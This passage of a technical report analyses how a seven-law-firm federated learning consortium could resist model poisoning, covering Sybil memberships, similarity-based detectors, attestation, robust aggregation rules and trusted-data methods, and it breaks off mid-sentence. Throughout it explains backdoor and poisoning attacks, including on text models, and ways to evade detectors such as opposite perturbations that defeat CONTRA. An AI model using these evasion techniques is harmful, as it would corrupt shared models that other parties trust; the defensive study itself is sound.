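NVIDIA's *System Command* describes a FLARE command that lets the administrator block a firm that has lost its key. The coordinator then refuses the firm, even after a restart, until somebody lifts the block. The command does not revoke the firm's certificate, which lasts 360 days. If the consortium gives the firm a new certificate under the same name and lifts the block, the stolen certificate would presumably work again too. Readmitting the firm under a new name would be safer. Flower avoids the problem because removal is permanent, and a removed firm needs new keys to return.

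### One firm with three memberships

In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence by appearing as several participants. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network cannot realistically prevent this without a trusted authority that confirms each identity belongs to a different party. Without one, a computer can only test a new identity itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for the new one.

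A test of whether participants are separate parties would have to require something that one party can't do twice at the same time, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. But a party with 20 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve 20 puzzles in that time and pass as 20 participants. Even a party with average resources can pass the test repeatedly under different names unless everyone takes it at once.

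References from existing members fail as a check if enough members are dishonest. For example, if a newcomer to the consortium needs two references, a member firm that already has one affiliate inside can supply both, and so admit as many more affiliates as it likes.

Law firms have trusted authorities in their regulators and company registers. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring each party gets only one identity. In practice someone has to check by hand, which may be too expensive for a large network but is easy for seven firms.

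A register confirms that a legal entity exists, but not that it is independent of the other applicants. Many international law firms consist of separately incorporated offices or partnerships that share a name. If one of the seven firms gets two such affiliates admitted, it controls three of the nine participants, and its share of the weight rises from 14% to 33% even though every certificate is genuine.

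The larger share also makes an attack easier to hide. To replace the shared model, a firm with one membership had to multiply its update by seven. With three memberships out of nine, it needs to multiply each update by only three. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) also gives a third as the largest share of malicious participants that Multi-Krum, a filter that drops the updates furthest from the rest, can withstand in theory.

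An experiment with handwritten digits suggests that participants with specialised data are especially exposed to poisoning. Each of ten honest participants held images of only one digit, and the attacker's participants held 1s labelled as 7s.

| | No attacker | One malicious participant | Two malicious participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s that the model read as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on the other digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

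Two malicious participants among twelve were enough because only one honest participant had any 1s. If only one of the seven firms handles shipping contracts, a rival with two memberships could probably outvote it on those contracts.

A sensible rule is to count everything under common control as one participant. The firm with two affiliates would keep its seventh of the weight and split it equally with them, so each of the three would have 1/21. The model would still learn from the affiliates' clauses, and the firm would gain no extra weight by splitting itself up.

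The consortium would have to define control. A network that shares profits and management should count as one participant, but a loose alliance of firms that refer clients to each other probably shouldn't. Control can also change during training if firms merge. If two of the seven merge and both certificates remain valid, the merged firm has 29% of the weight, so members should have to report a merger before it takes effect.

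Shared vendors are harder to find because they don't appear in any ownership record. If three independent firms pay the same company to run their training, an employee of that company, or an intruder in its systems, could alter updates that carry 43% of the weight. Applicants should have to name whoever operates their training software and holds their keys.

### Updates that are too alike

If an affiliate gets through admission, the coordinator might notice that its updates resemble another member's. Fung and colleagues built a defence called FoolsGold on this idea. They expected Sybils with a common goal to send more similar updates than honest participants with different data.

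FoolsGold measures similarity by the angle between two updates *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

FoolsGold compares firms' updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Scaling an update doesn't change its direction, so an attacker can't avoid detection by scaling. Because updates vary randomly from round to round, FoolsGold also takes past rounds into account. The coordinator has to see each firm's updates separately, which secure aggregation would prevent.

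FoolsGold gives less weight to a participant whose updates closely match another's. In a simplified version, the weight is 1 minus the participant's highest similarity to anyone else. Two Sybils with a similarity of 0.95 would each get 0.05. An honest firm with a similarity of 0.60 to both would get 0.40. To reduce the penalty on honest firms, FoolsGold has a pardoning step, which here multiplies the firm's similarity by 0.60/0.95. This lowers the similarity to 0.38 and raises the firm's weight to 0.62.

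Pardoning doesn't help honest firms that closely resemble each other. Finance lawyers often start from the same industry-standard loan agreements, so their clauses, and therefore their updates, may be nearly the same. Suppose three of the seven firms are honest finance firms whose updates have similarities of 0.95 to one another, while all other similarities are 0.30. The three get a weight of 0.05 each and the other four get 0.70 each. The three firms' combined share of the total weight falls from 43% to 5%, while the share of each other firm rises from 14% to 24%, so the defence would increase the influence of a saboteur among those four.

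The damage arises when only some of the firms are similar to each other. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) explains that FoolsGold rescales the scores so that the highest is 1, because it assumes that at least one participant is honest. If all seven firms were equally alike, they would therefore all keep the same weight.

In *CONTRA* (2021), Awan, Luo and Li tried to improve on FoolsGold by averaging each participant's highest similarities to others instead of using only its closest match. They also gave each participant a reputation score that fell when its updates looked too much like others'. The coordinator was less likely to select participants with low scores for later rounds.

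In one test, they trained a model on loan records divided among 50 participants, one for each US state. This resembles data held by a group of institutions more closely than the usual artificial division does. Malicious participants changed one label to another. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 85%.

| Malicious participants | Accuracy with FoolsGold | Accuracy with CONTRA | Attack success with FoolsGold | Attack success with CONTRA |
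|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 77.4% | 83.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| 33% | 76.4% | 81.5% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 74.9% | 81.2% | 6.1% | 2.3% |

CONTRA did better than FoolsGold on both measures here and on average across the two image datasets. The abstract's claim that CONTRA halves the loss of accuracy is slightly overstated, since the paper's average losses are 9.9 points for FoolsGold and 5.5 for CONTRA, a reduction of 44%.

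These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the consortium couldn't rely on them. Its most likely attacker is a single firm, with no accomplices sending similar updates. When Awan and colleagues reduced the number of attackers from 20 to one, the attack's success rate rose from 1.9% to 8.4%. Adding Multi-Krum lowered it to 2.7%. Reputation scores would also have no effect, because the coordinator never has to choose among the seven firms.

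Two affiliates could avoid detection by adding opposite changes to the same harmful update. Suppose they both want to send (1, 0). If one sends (1, 2) and the other sends (1, −2), the average is still (1, 0), but the cosine similarity between their updates falls from 1 to −0.6. Awan and colleagues acknowledge that this could defeat CONTRA and leave a solution to future work.

CONTRA also appears to penalise honest participants with similar data. When participants' data was almost identically distributed, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 83.2% to 78.5% as the number taking part in each round rose from 10 to 40 out of 100. The drop disappeared when participants went through their data five times per round.

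Seven firms form only 21 pairs, so a person can look into any that stand out. The coordinator could ask whether the two firms share an owner, a vendor or a set of templates before it changes either firm's weight. Automatic penalties make more sense in a federation of thousands of anonymous phones.

### Checking which program ran

FLARE's administrator approves a participant's identity but not the software on its computers, so an admitted firm could still run altered training software. Remote attestation can partly address this. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it with a key built into the chip. The coordinator accepts updates only if the fingerprint matches that of the training program the consortium approved.

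NVIDIA says FLARE can use processors and graphics chips from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA for this. The same hardware can protect updates at the coordinator. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.0* describes a version that runs on a firm's own premises, using an AMD processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip.

If attestation works as intended and the approved program also signs the update inside the protected area, a firm cannot multiply its update by seven or replace it. Attestation would also prevent a firm from training one adapter on honest examples for inspection and another on poisoned ones for the shared model. The program could also report how many clauses it used, though that number might include copies of the same clause.

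Attestation doesn't show that the training data is accurate. Suppose a firm relabels 300 change-of-control clauses as low risk and gives them to the approved program. The program trains on them correctly, and the hardware confirms this. The firm can't scale up the resulting update, but it can repeat the process in every round. *Fortifying Federated Learning Towards Trustworthiness via Auditable Data Valuation* describes trusted hardware as good at verifying computations but limited in detecting poisoned data.

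That paper proposes checking the data on each participant's computers, and assumes the check runs inside a trusted environment. The check discards examples too far from what is typical across the federation. For the seven firms, it might well discard a shipping specialist's legitimate clauses along with any poisoned ones.

In FLARE, attestation also conflicts with letting each firm create its own key. NVIDIA says the distributed procedure, which lets firms do this, doesn't directly support trusted hardware because every participant needs a matching configuration. It recommends the centralised procedure instead, so the firms would have to either trust an administrator with their private keys or adapt the software themselves.

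### Insiders and compromised firms

An honest firm can send a harmful update without knowing it. A lawyer about to leave for a rival might give some clauses false labels, or an intruder in the firm's network might edit the training folder without using the firm's signing key. The firm's software would then train on the false labels, sign the update and send it over an authenticated connection. Fung and colleagues assume that attackers can get past account checks by compromising honest participants.

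The consortium can't fully control how well its members protect themselves. NVIDIA's stated principle for FLARE is that each participant runs its own security and no central authority can override that participant's decisions. This suits law firms with their own duties to clients, but it also means an intruder can get in through whichever of the seven members is least secure.

FLARE issues separate certificates to individual users, with roles that limit what they may do, so the consortium can tell which person started a training job. But someone can edit a spreadsheet of labels before training without a FLARE certificate. Each firm could require a second lawyer to approve changes to labels, which would also catch some honest mistakes.

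Revoking a key helps only after somebody notices a problem, and a compromised firm may have no reason to suspect one. Comparing updates could reveal an intruder who planted the same backdoor at two firms, perhaps through a shared vendor, but probably not an intruder who compromised only one firm.

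## Combining updates safely and detecting abnormal ones

A law firm with a valid membership and its own signing key can still send a harmful update. The coordinator can limit the damage through robust aggregation, which combines updates so that extreme values have little influence, or it can try to find the harmful update and leave it out. Both approaches compare a firm's update with others, so both can mistake an honest firm with unusual work for a saboteur.

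Most of the tests below used images or tables of personal records. A few used text such as tweets and news articles, but none used legal documents, so any conclusion about law firms drawn from these tests is an inference.

### Limiting the length of an update

The simplest defence is norm clipping. The coordinator sets a maximum length *M* and shrinks any longer update to that length while keeping its direction:

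$$\Delta_k'=\frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M\right)} .$$

The coordinator could reject long updates instead, but the two defences are equivalent if the attacker knows *M* and always stays within it, as *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) assumes.

With seven equally weighted firms, clipping prevents any one firm from moving the shared model by more than *M*/7 in a round. This undoes the multiplication by seven that model replacement relies on. If *M* were the length of the unscaled update in the earlier example, the parameter would reach 0.516 instead of 0.619, though the attacker could push it further in the next round.

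*M* is hard to choose because a high limit has no effect and a low one shortens honest updates. Updates also tend to shrink during training, so a limit that suits round 2 may be far too high by round 18. The coordinator could reset *M* in each round to the median length of the seven updates, but this would usually shorten three of them even if every firm were honest.

In text models, clipping weakens backdoors without removing them. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports tests on Reddit comments in which three backdoors still worked about 62%, 60% and 70% of the time after clipping. Adding a little random noise after clipping lowered the first two rates to 57% and 55%, but also reduced accuracy on the model's main task from 20% to 17%. On a collection of tweets, the backdoor success rate was 43% with clipping alone and 35%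 with added noise. In the word-prediction tests from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor made the model much worse at its main task.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinator can also stop averaging the updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if a rule only multiplies the updates by fixed weights and adds them, a single Byzantine participant can make the result any value it chooses. Changing the weights doesn't help unless the coordinator already knows whose weight to set to zero.

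The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and uses the middle value that the firms sent. The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It drops the *b* highest and *b* lowest values and averages the rest:

$$g_j=\frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{k\in U_j}\Delta_{k,j},$$

where *U*ⱼ is the set of firms whose values for parameter *j* remain.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and selects one of them. The coordinator first decides how many bad participants, *f*, it wants to withstand. It then gives each firm the score

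$$s(k)=\sum_{l\in N_k}\lVert\Delta_k-\Delta_l\rVert^2,$$

where *N*ₖ contains the *n* − *f* − 2 updates closest to firm *k*'s. The firm with the lowest score supplies the whole change to the shared model.

Krum ignores the most distant updates when it calculates each update's score. A simpler rule, picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, would let two colluding firms get their update chosen. One firm would send an update so extreme that it drags the average far from the honest updates, and the other would send that average, which would then have the smallest total.

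| Rule | Number of bad participants, *f*, that it can withstand | Limit for seven firms |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | None | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | *f* ≤ *b*, where *b* < *n*/2 | 3, if it drops three values at each end |
| Median | *f* < *n*/2 | 3 |
| Krum | 2*f* + 2 < *n* | 2 |

The condition for the trimmed mean comes from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019). *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes an adapted version of Krum that raises the limit to *f* < *n*/2. Clipping has no such limit, because each extra bad firm adds at most *M*/7 of harm.

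These limits say little about how accurate the result will be. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared error of an adapted Krum is at most

$$\kappa=6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the variance of the honest updates. For seven firms, κ is 7.2 with one bad participant, 10 with two and 24 with three. The guarantee therefore becomes much weaker before it disappears.

Multi-Krum averages the updates with the best Krum scores instead of using only the best one. Practitioners often prefer it to Krum because it does better in experiments, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their bounds on its error are never worse than their bounds for Krum.

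The original proofs for all three rules assume that every honest participant draws its data from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the results are encouraging. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, show that for a well-behaved class of problems, no method can have an error much below

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

where α is the share of bad participants, *m* is the number of participants and *n* is here the number of examples each one holds. The trimmed mean achieves this. If each of the seven firms has 5,000 clauses and one firm is malicious, the first term is about 0.002 and the second, the ordinary sampling error, is about 0.005. The formula leaves out constants, so the comparison is rough, but both terms shrink as the firms add clauses.

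Krum's proof also requires the honest updates to agree closely. With seven firms and one attacker, the true gradient must be more than 4.2 times as long as the typical distance between it and an honest update. With two attackers, the factor is 7.3. Gradients approach zero towards the end of training, so the condition is likely to fail then, which is also when a patient attacker would act.

### A specialist and a saboteur

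Suppose the seven firms send these changes for one parameter: 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.0 and −10. The 3.0 comes from an honest shipping specialist and the −10 from an attacker. The six honest changes average 1.37, which is the result the coordinator wants. The plain average of all seven is −0.26, so the parameter would move in the wrong direction.

The median is 1.0, and the mean after trimming one value at each end is 1.04. For Krum with *f* = 1, each firm's score is the sum of the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. A firm at 1.0 scores 0.06 (0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04), the firm at 1.1 scores 0.07, the specialist 14.85 and the attacker 484. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, which here is 1.0.

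All three rules remove the specialist along with the attacker. The trimmed mean of 1.04 is exactly what the five similar firms would have got if the specialist had never joined. The table also shows the results when the seventh firm sends a more moderate value or is honest.

| Rule | Seventh firm sends −10 | Seventh firm sends −0.5 | Seventh firm is honest and sends 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest firms | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.31 |
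| Plain average | −0.26 | 1.10 | 1.31 |
| Average after clipping at 2 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, one value from each end | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping six updates | 1.37 | 0.78 | 1.03 |

Multi-Krum gets exactly the right answer against the crude attack. But if the attacker sends −0.5, its update is closer to the main group than the specialist's is, so Multi-Krum drops the specialist and keeps the attacker. In that column, the plain average is closer to the honest average than the result of any defence. In the last column, where nobody is attacking, the plain average is exactly right and every defence loses some accuracy.

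An attacker that only wants to suppress the specialist's contribution doesn't need to send an extreme value. Sending 0.9 produces the same median and trimmed mean as sending −10, and 0.9 would not look suspicious.

In a real model, the median and the trimmed mean lose the specialist's contribution only on parameters where it differs from the others. Krum discards six whole updates in every round, and it can discard one largely because of a single parameter. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* notes that one parameter can have a large effect on the distance between two models.

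Krum also creates a confidentiality risk for law firms. Every firm receives the old and new shared models, and with Krum the difference between them is one firm's update. The other six firms, all competitors, could try to reconstruct that firm's clauses from it, whereas averaging at least mixes all seven firms' updates together.

### Why no rule can get this right every time

A better rule for combining updates can't fully solve the problem, because an honest specialist and an attacker can send the same update. Suppose six firms send 1.0 and a seventh sends 3.0. The average of the honest updates is 1.29 if the seventh firm is an honest specialist and 1.00 if it's an attacker. The coordinator receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 1.14, halfway between the two averages, which is wrong by 0.14 either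 way. If the seventh firm sends 5.0, the smallest possible worst-case error doubles to 0.29.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove a general version of this. If δ is the share of bad participants and ζ² measures how much the honest participants' gradients differ, then for any training method there are cases in which the squared gradient at the end is at least of the order of

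$$\delta\,\zeta^2 .$$

It would be zero at a perfect solution. Unlike the error in Yin and colleagues' formula, this floor does not depend on how many gradients the participants compute or how long they train.

There is an exception, because a large enough model may be able to fit every honest participant's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink towards zero, so an attacker that keeps sending large ones stands out. But the proof requires the differences between firms to be small. If one firm in seven is bad and an unspecified constant in the condition is set to 1, a firm's gradient could typically differ from the average by only about a third of the average's length.

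The exception does not apply when labels contradict each other. If a Californian firm rates a non-compete clause as high risk and an English firm rates the same wording as low risk, no model can match both labels unless its input also identifies the governing law. Adding the governing law to each example would therefore help the defences as well as the model.

### Mixing the updates first

Karimireddy and colleagues also tested the rules with no attacker. They divided handwritten digits unevenly among 20 participants, with some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while the median reached 80.4% because its model had learned only the two or three most common digits.

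Their remedy is bucketing. In each round, the coordinator shuffles the updates, puts them into groups of *s*, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. These averages differ less from one another than the updates do. But one bad update corrupts its whole group's average, so the share of bad inputs may rise by a factor of *s*.

In a second test with 25 participants, five attackers all copied one honest participant's update. The copies give that participant too much weight, and no filter can distinguish them from the original. The table compares both tests with and without bucketing in groups of two.

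| Accuracy on handwritten digits | No attackers | No attackers, with bucketing | Copying attack | Copying attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the right result, such as the previous round's, and limits how far each update can move the result from that guess. Bucketing improves every robust rule under the copying attack, but plain averaging still matches or beats them all, because copying an honest update does little harm to an average.

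Bucketing works less well with only seven firms. Groups of two leave four averages, and Krum needs at least five to withstand one attacker. The median can still withstand one, but it excludes the specialist in the example above. No matter how the coordinator shuffles the seven values, the attacker's group has the lowest average. The specialist's group has the highest, unless the specialist is grouped with the attacker. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so it leaves out the lowest and highest groups, including any honest firms in them. Bucketing would help more in a consortium where every firm differs somewhat from the others than in one with a single outlier.

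Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centred clipping for practical use. In the seven-firm example, with a starting guess of 1.0 and a limit of 2, it gives 1.03 when the attacker sends −10 and matches the plain average in the other two columns. That limit is favourable because it is just large enough to leave the specialist's update unclipped, and a coordinator wouldn't know to choose it. The method's guarantee also covers only up to 10% bad participants, and one attacker among seven firms is 14%.

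### Looking for the bad update

A detector scores each update and rejects some based on their scores. The simplest scores measure an update's distance from the others or its angle to them, as the checks for duplicate identities do. Three detectors of this general kind missed almost all the malicious adapters in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

Clustering methods sort the updates into groups, and some always use two groups and trust only the larger one. Zhang and colleagues, who developed EnCAgg, point out that this discards honest updates whenever nobody is attacking. In a consortium of six similar firms and a specialist, such a method would probably reject the specialist's updates in every round.

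FLAME doesn't require a fixed number of groups. *DOPA* (2025), a paper about backdoors planted by a single participant, describes FLAME as combining clustering with a clipping limit that adapts to the updates, then adding a little noise. In that paper's tests, FLAME had to allow for two attackers, so the trusted cluster had to contain at least *n* − 2 of the *n* updates. With the seven firms, that would be five, and the five similar firms would form the cluster without the specialist. If FLAME allowed for only one attacker, it would need a cluster of six, and there might not be one that large.

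As with the digits and phone-sensor data described earlier, FLAME failed against XFED when Mouri and colleagues tested it on photographs. Accuracy fell from 84% to 17%.

FLDetector, published in 2022, uses each participant's own past to predict its next update, then measures how far the real update is from the prediction. It averages these distances over several rounds and flags participants whose averages form a clearly higher group. This suits a specialist firm, whose updates may be unusual but consistent. However, an honest firm could look suspicious after it hires a shipping team and adds the team's contracts to its training data. A firm that has trained correctly on mislabelled clauses since the first round would probably pass, because its updates all come from the same bad data.

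### EnCAgg: two firms as a reference

EnCAgg uses the participants that the coordinator knows to be honest as a reference for judging the rest. In each round, the coordinator takes these steps:

1. It finds the two directions in which the updates differ most, using principal component analysis, and plots each update as a point in two dimensions.
2. It chooses a radius from the distances between the points of the known honest participants.
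3. It forms clusters of points that have enough neighbours within that radius, and trusts the cluster that contains the reference participants or lies closest to them.
4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the trusted cluster. These can connect it to honest updates that lie just outside.
5. It clusters again and averages the original updates that end up in the trusted cluster, giving each the same weight.

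Zhang and colleagues tested this with 20 participants on images and 50 on MIND, a dataset for recommending news articles. MIND is somewhat closer to legal work because it is text. The table reports accuracy for the CIFAR-10 photographs and AUC for MIND, where guessing gives an AUC of 50. They used the Min-Max attack, which keeps harmful updates within the spread of honest ones, with up to 10% of participants attacking in any round.

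| | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, attack | News, no attack | News, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0 | 43.3 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 71.4 | 52.9 | 51.9 |
| Median | 62.1 | 32.6 | 54.1 | 51.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2 | 38.2 | 61.3 | 50.7 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 80.6 | 65.2 | 64.8 |

On the news data, the classic rules Krum and the median did little better than guessing even without an attack, so these defences did almost as much damage as the attack. EnCAgg lost almost no accuracy with or without an attack. It also remained effective when 60% of participants were malicious, because it relies on its references instead of an honest majority.

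Seven law firms would have trouble reproducing this, even if they could agree on two competitors to trust. The settings require five neighbouring points to form a cluster, which is easy with 20 participants but needs near-unanimity among seven. The method also discards any point more than three times the radius from every known honest participant, so the artificial points help only firms that are slightly unusual. If the references sent 1.0 and 1.2 in the one-parameter example, the radius would be 0.2, and the specialist at 3.0 would be far outside the permitted distance of 0.6.

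### GuardFed: a score for direction and fairness

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, use a small dataset held by the coordinator as the reference. The coordinator trains its own model on that data and compares each participant's update with its own. It also measures *F*, the gap between two groups of people in how often the participant's model correctly identifies positive cases. The trust score is

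$$\text{Trust}_k=\max(0,\cos\theta_k)\;e^{-\tau F_k},$$

where θₖ is the angle between the participant's update and the reference update, and τ sets how heavily unfairness counts. The coordinator averages only the updates whose scores exceed a threshold.

The tests used two tables of personal records, COMPAS for predicting reoffending and Adult for predicting income. In each round, 20 of 100 participants took part, and 20% of participants were malicious. The coordinator held 1% of the original training data plus synthetic records equal to another 4%. In the hardest test, some attackers damaged accuracy while others switched people's recorded group.

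| Uneven data, divided attackers | Accuracy on COMPAS | Fairness gap on COMPAS | Accuracy on Adult | Fairness gap on Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 54.6% | 0.034 | 78.3% | 0.025 |
| Median | 65.3% | 0.258 | 82.1% | 0.018 |
| GuardFed | 65.8% | 0.055 | 82.6% | 0.015 |

GuardFed is only half a point more accurate than the median, and its main advantage is a much smaller fairness gap on COMPAS. The small gaps for plain averaging mean little, because an inaccurate model can be equally bad for both groups. On Adult, GuardFed has almost no advantage over the median, and when the participants' data was similar, the median's gap was smaller, at 0.020 against 0.051. Li and colleagues also tested a division of the data that they call highly uneven, but researchers often test far more uneven ones.

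The consortium could replace the groups of people with practice areas and measure, for example, whether a model finds high-risk clauses as reliably in shipping contracts as in loans. This could penalise a specialist firm. Suppose a generalist and a shipping specialist both have a cosine of 0.6 with the reference, but the gap between practice areas is 0.05 for the generalist's model and 0.30 for the specialist's. With τ = 5, the generalist scores 0.47 and the specialist 0.13. Any threshold between these scores would exclude the firm that knows most about shipping. The coordinator would also need trusted legal data of its own, which it could not take from the firms' files.

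### Attackers who know the defence

Some attacks are designed for attackers who don't know how the coordinator combines updates. In a law firm consortium, an attacker would almost certainly know this, because the members would have to agree on the rule before they joined.

Fang and colleagues' attack, which adapts to the rule, shows how much this knowledge can matter. Mouri and colleagues tried it against the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, with 20% malicious participants. The loss of accuracy ranged from 0.9 points for the median on phone-sensor data to 52.4 points for the trimmed mean on photographs. The attackers also had access to all of one another's updates, which a lone law firm wouldn't have.

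Zhang and colleagues, who designed EnCAgg, also built an attack against it. EnCAgg first reduces each update to two dimensions, so the attacker keeps its point close to the honest ones there and puts the harmful change in directions that the reduction discards. With 10% of participants malicious, EnCAgg reached 97.5% accuracy, but plain averaging reached 95.5%, so the attack was too weak for this result to prove much. With 60% malicious, EnCAgg reached 94.7%, while every other method scored between 69% and 77%. The paper doesn't name the dataset for this test, and designers rarely build the strongest attacks on their own defence.

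A law firm would need a fairly accurate estimate of its rivals' updates to use this attack, because those updates determine which two directions the coordinator plots. The firm may be able to estimate them from past changes to the shared model, but nobody has tested how well that works with seven participants.

The tests above involved at least 20 participants. The language-model experiments, in which older defences helped little, had ten clients and are the closest to the consortium's size.

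### How often an alarm is wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 updates are poisoned, and a detector catches 80% of poisoned updates but wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. It will flag 8 poisoned updates and about 20 of the 990 honest ones, so only 8 of about 28 alarms, or about 29%, are correct.

Seven firms training for 20 rounds send 140 updates. What an alarm means depends on how often somebody attacks:

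| | Correct alarms expected | False alarms expected | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 0 | 2.8 | 0% |
| One firm poisons only the last round | 0.8 | 2.8 | 22% |
| One firm poisons every round | 16 | 2.4 | 87% |

The detector is most useful against a persistent attacker. A firm that plants a backdoor in the last round, when no later training will overwrite it, is harder to catch and harder to tell from a false alarm.

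Even if the consortium waits until the same firm has triggered several alarms, those alarms may only confirm that the firm does unusual work, which the consortium already knew. Unusual data causes many false alarms, so they don't strike firms at random. With an overall false alarm rate of 2%, random false alarms would give an honest firm less than a 1% chance of triggering three or more in 20 rounds. But if all seven firms are honest and the specialist accounts for every false alarm, the detector flags the specialist in 14% of rounds, and the specialist has about a 55% chance of triggering at least three alarms in 20 rounds.

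### When the alarm accuses a competitor

A false alarm on a phone network wastes one update out of thousands, but in the consortium it means a named law firm is accused of sabotaging its competitors. Those competitors may decide what happens to the firm, and they benefit if a strong rival leaves. The accused firm may be unable to clear itself without showing them confidential files.

Excluding an honest firm can also help the real attacker. With six firms left, each has 16.7% of the weight instead of 14.3%. If the excluded firm was the only one with shipping contracts, no remaining firm has data that contradicts false labels on shipping clauses. An attacker could even aim for this result, since it only has to look less unusual than the specialist, as in the −0.5 example.

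The coordinator should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate and start with steps it can reverse. It could leave the update out for one round, or ask the firm to train again from the same shared model and see whether the result is similar. A similar result would suggest that the firm's data caused the unusual update, but it wouldn't show whether the data had been poisoned. An alarm can reveal something confidential, such as a sudden increase in insolvency work, so someone who works for none of the members should handle the case and contact the flagged firm before telling the others.

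Clipping applies the same limit to every firm, so it doesn't single out any of them as a suspect. For seven firms with different practices, clipping or centred clipping is probably a better default than Krum or the median. A detector would be used only to choose which updates a person should examine. Clipping reduces the harm from a single large update, but a small bias that one firm repeats in every round would still get through.

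## Testing whether an update improves the model

An update can differ from all the others and still improve the shared model. Methods that compare updates with one another tend to shrink or discard the shipping specialist's contribution, even though no other firm can supply it. It is more direct to add the update to the model and test whether the model then labels clauses more accurately.

If *W* is the current shared model and *A* is its accuracy on a set of test clauses, firm *k*'s update gains

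$$\text{gain}_k=A(W+\Delta_k)-A(W).$$

The result depends on what is in the test. Suppose the specialist's update raises accuracy on shipping clauses from 60% to 80% but lowers it by half a point on everything else. If shipping makes up 2% of the test, overall accuracy changes by 0.02 × 20 − 0.98 × 0.5, or −0.09 points, so the update looks slightly harmful. If shipping makes up 10%, accuracy rises by 1.55 points. A saboteur whose update changes no answers on the test scores zero, which is better than the specialist's score when shipping makes up only 2%.

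The coordinator can test an update on its own data, the firms can test it on their files, or the firms can use cryptography to pool test data while keeping each firm's data unreadable to everyone else. The experiments below used images, loan records and phone-sensor data, so applying their results to law firms is an inference.

### Trusted examples held by the coordinator

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the coordinator a small set of examples that it has collected and labelled itself. In each round, the coordinator trains on them as a firm would, which produces a reference update Δ₀. It then processes the firms' updates in three steps:

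1. It gives each update the same trust score as GuardFed but without the fairness term: *T*ₖ = max(0, cos θₖ), where θₖ is the update's angle to the reference.
2. It rescales each update to the length of the reference:

$$\bar\Delta_k=\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k .$$

3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores:

$$\Delta=\frac{\sum_k T_k\,\bar\Delta_k}{\sum_k T_k}.$$

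As a shortcut, the coordinator assumes that updates pointing roughly the same way as the reference are helpful, and never measures whether they improve accuracy.

Suppose five generalist firms have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the reference, the shipping specialist has 0.2, and a saboteur multiplies its update by seven and has −0.3. The saboteur scores zero, so each generalist gets 19% of the weight and the specialist gets 6%. But if the saboteur mixes a backdoor into honest work and reaches 0.6, it gets 16% of the weight, three times the specialist's share. Rescaling still cancels the multiplication by seven, so the saboteur would have to build up the backdoor over several rounds.

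Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 trusted examples. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 20 attackers among 100 participants, an attack designed against the median and trimmed mean raised the error rate of plain averaging from 16% to 81%. With FLTrust, the error rate rose only from 18% to 20%, and an attack designed against FLTrust itself did no more damage. The trusted examples can be too few to train a good model on their own. On handwritten digits, a model trained only on them had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for the federated model.

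They do have to be representative. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the trusted examples from a single class and measured the error:

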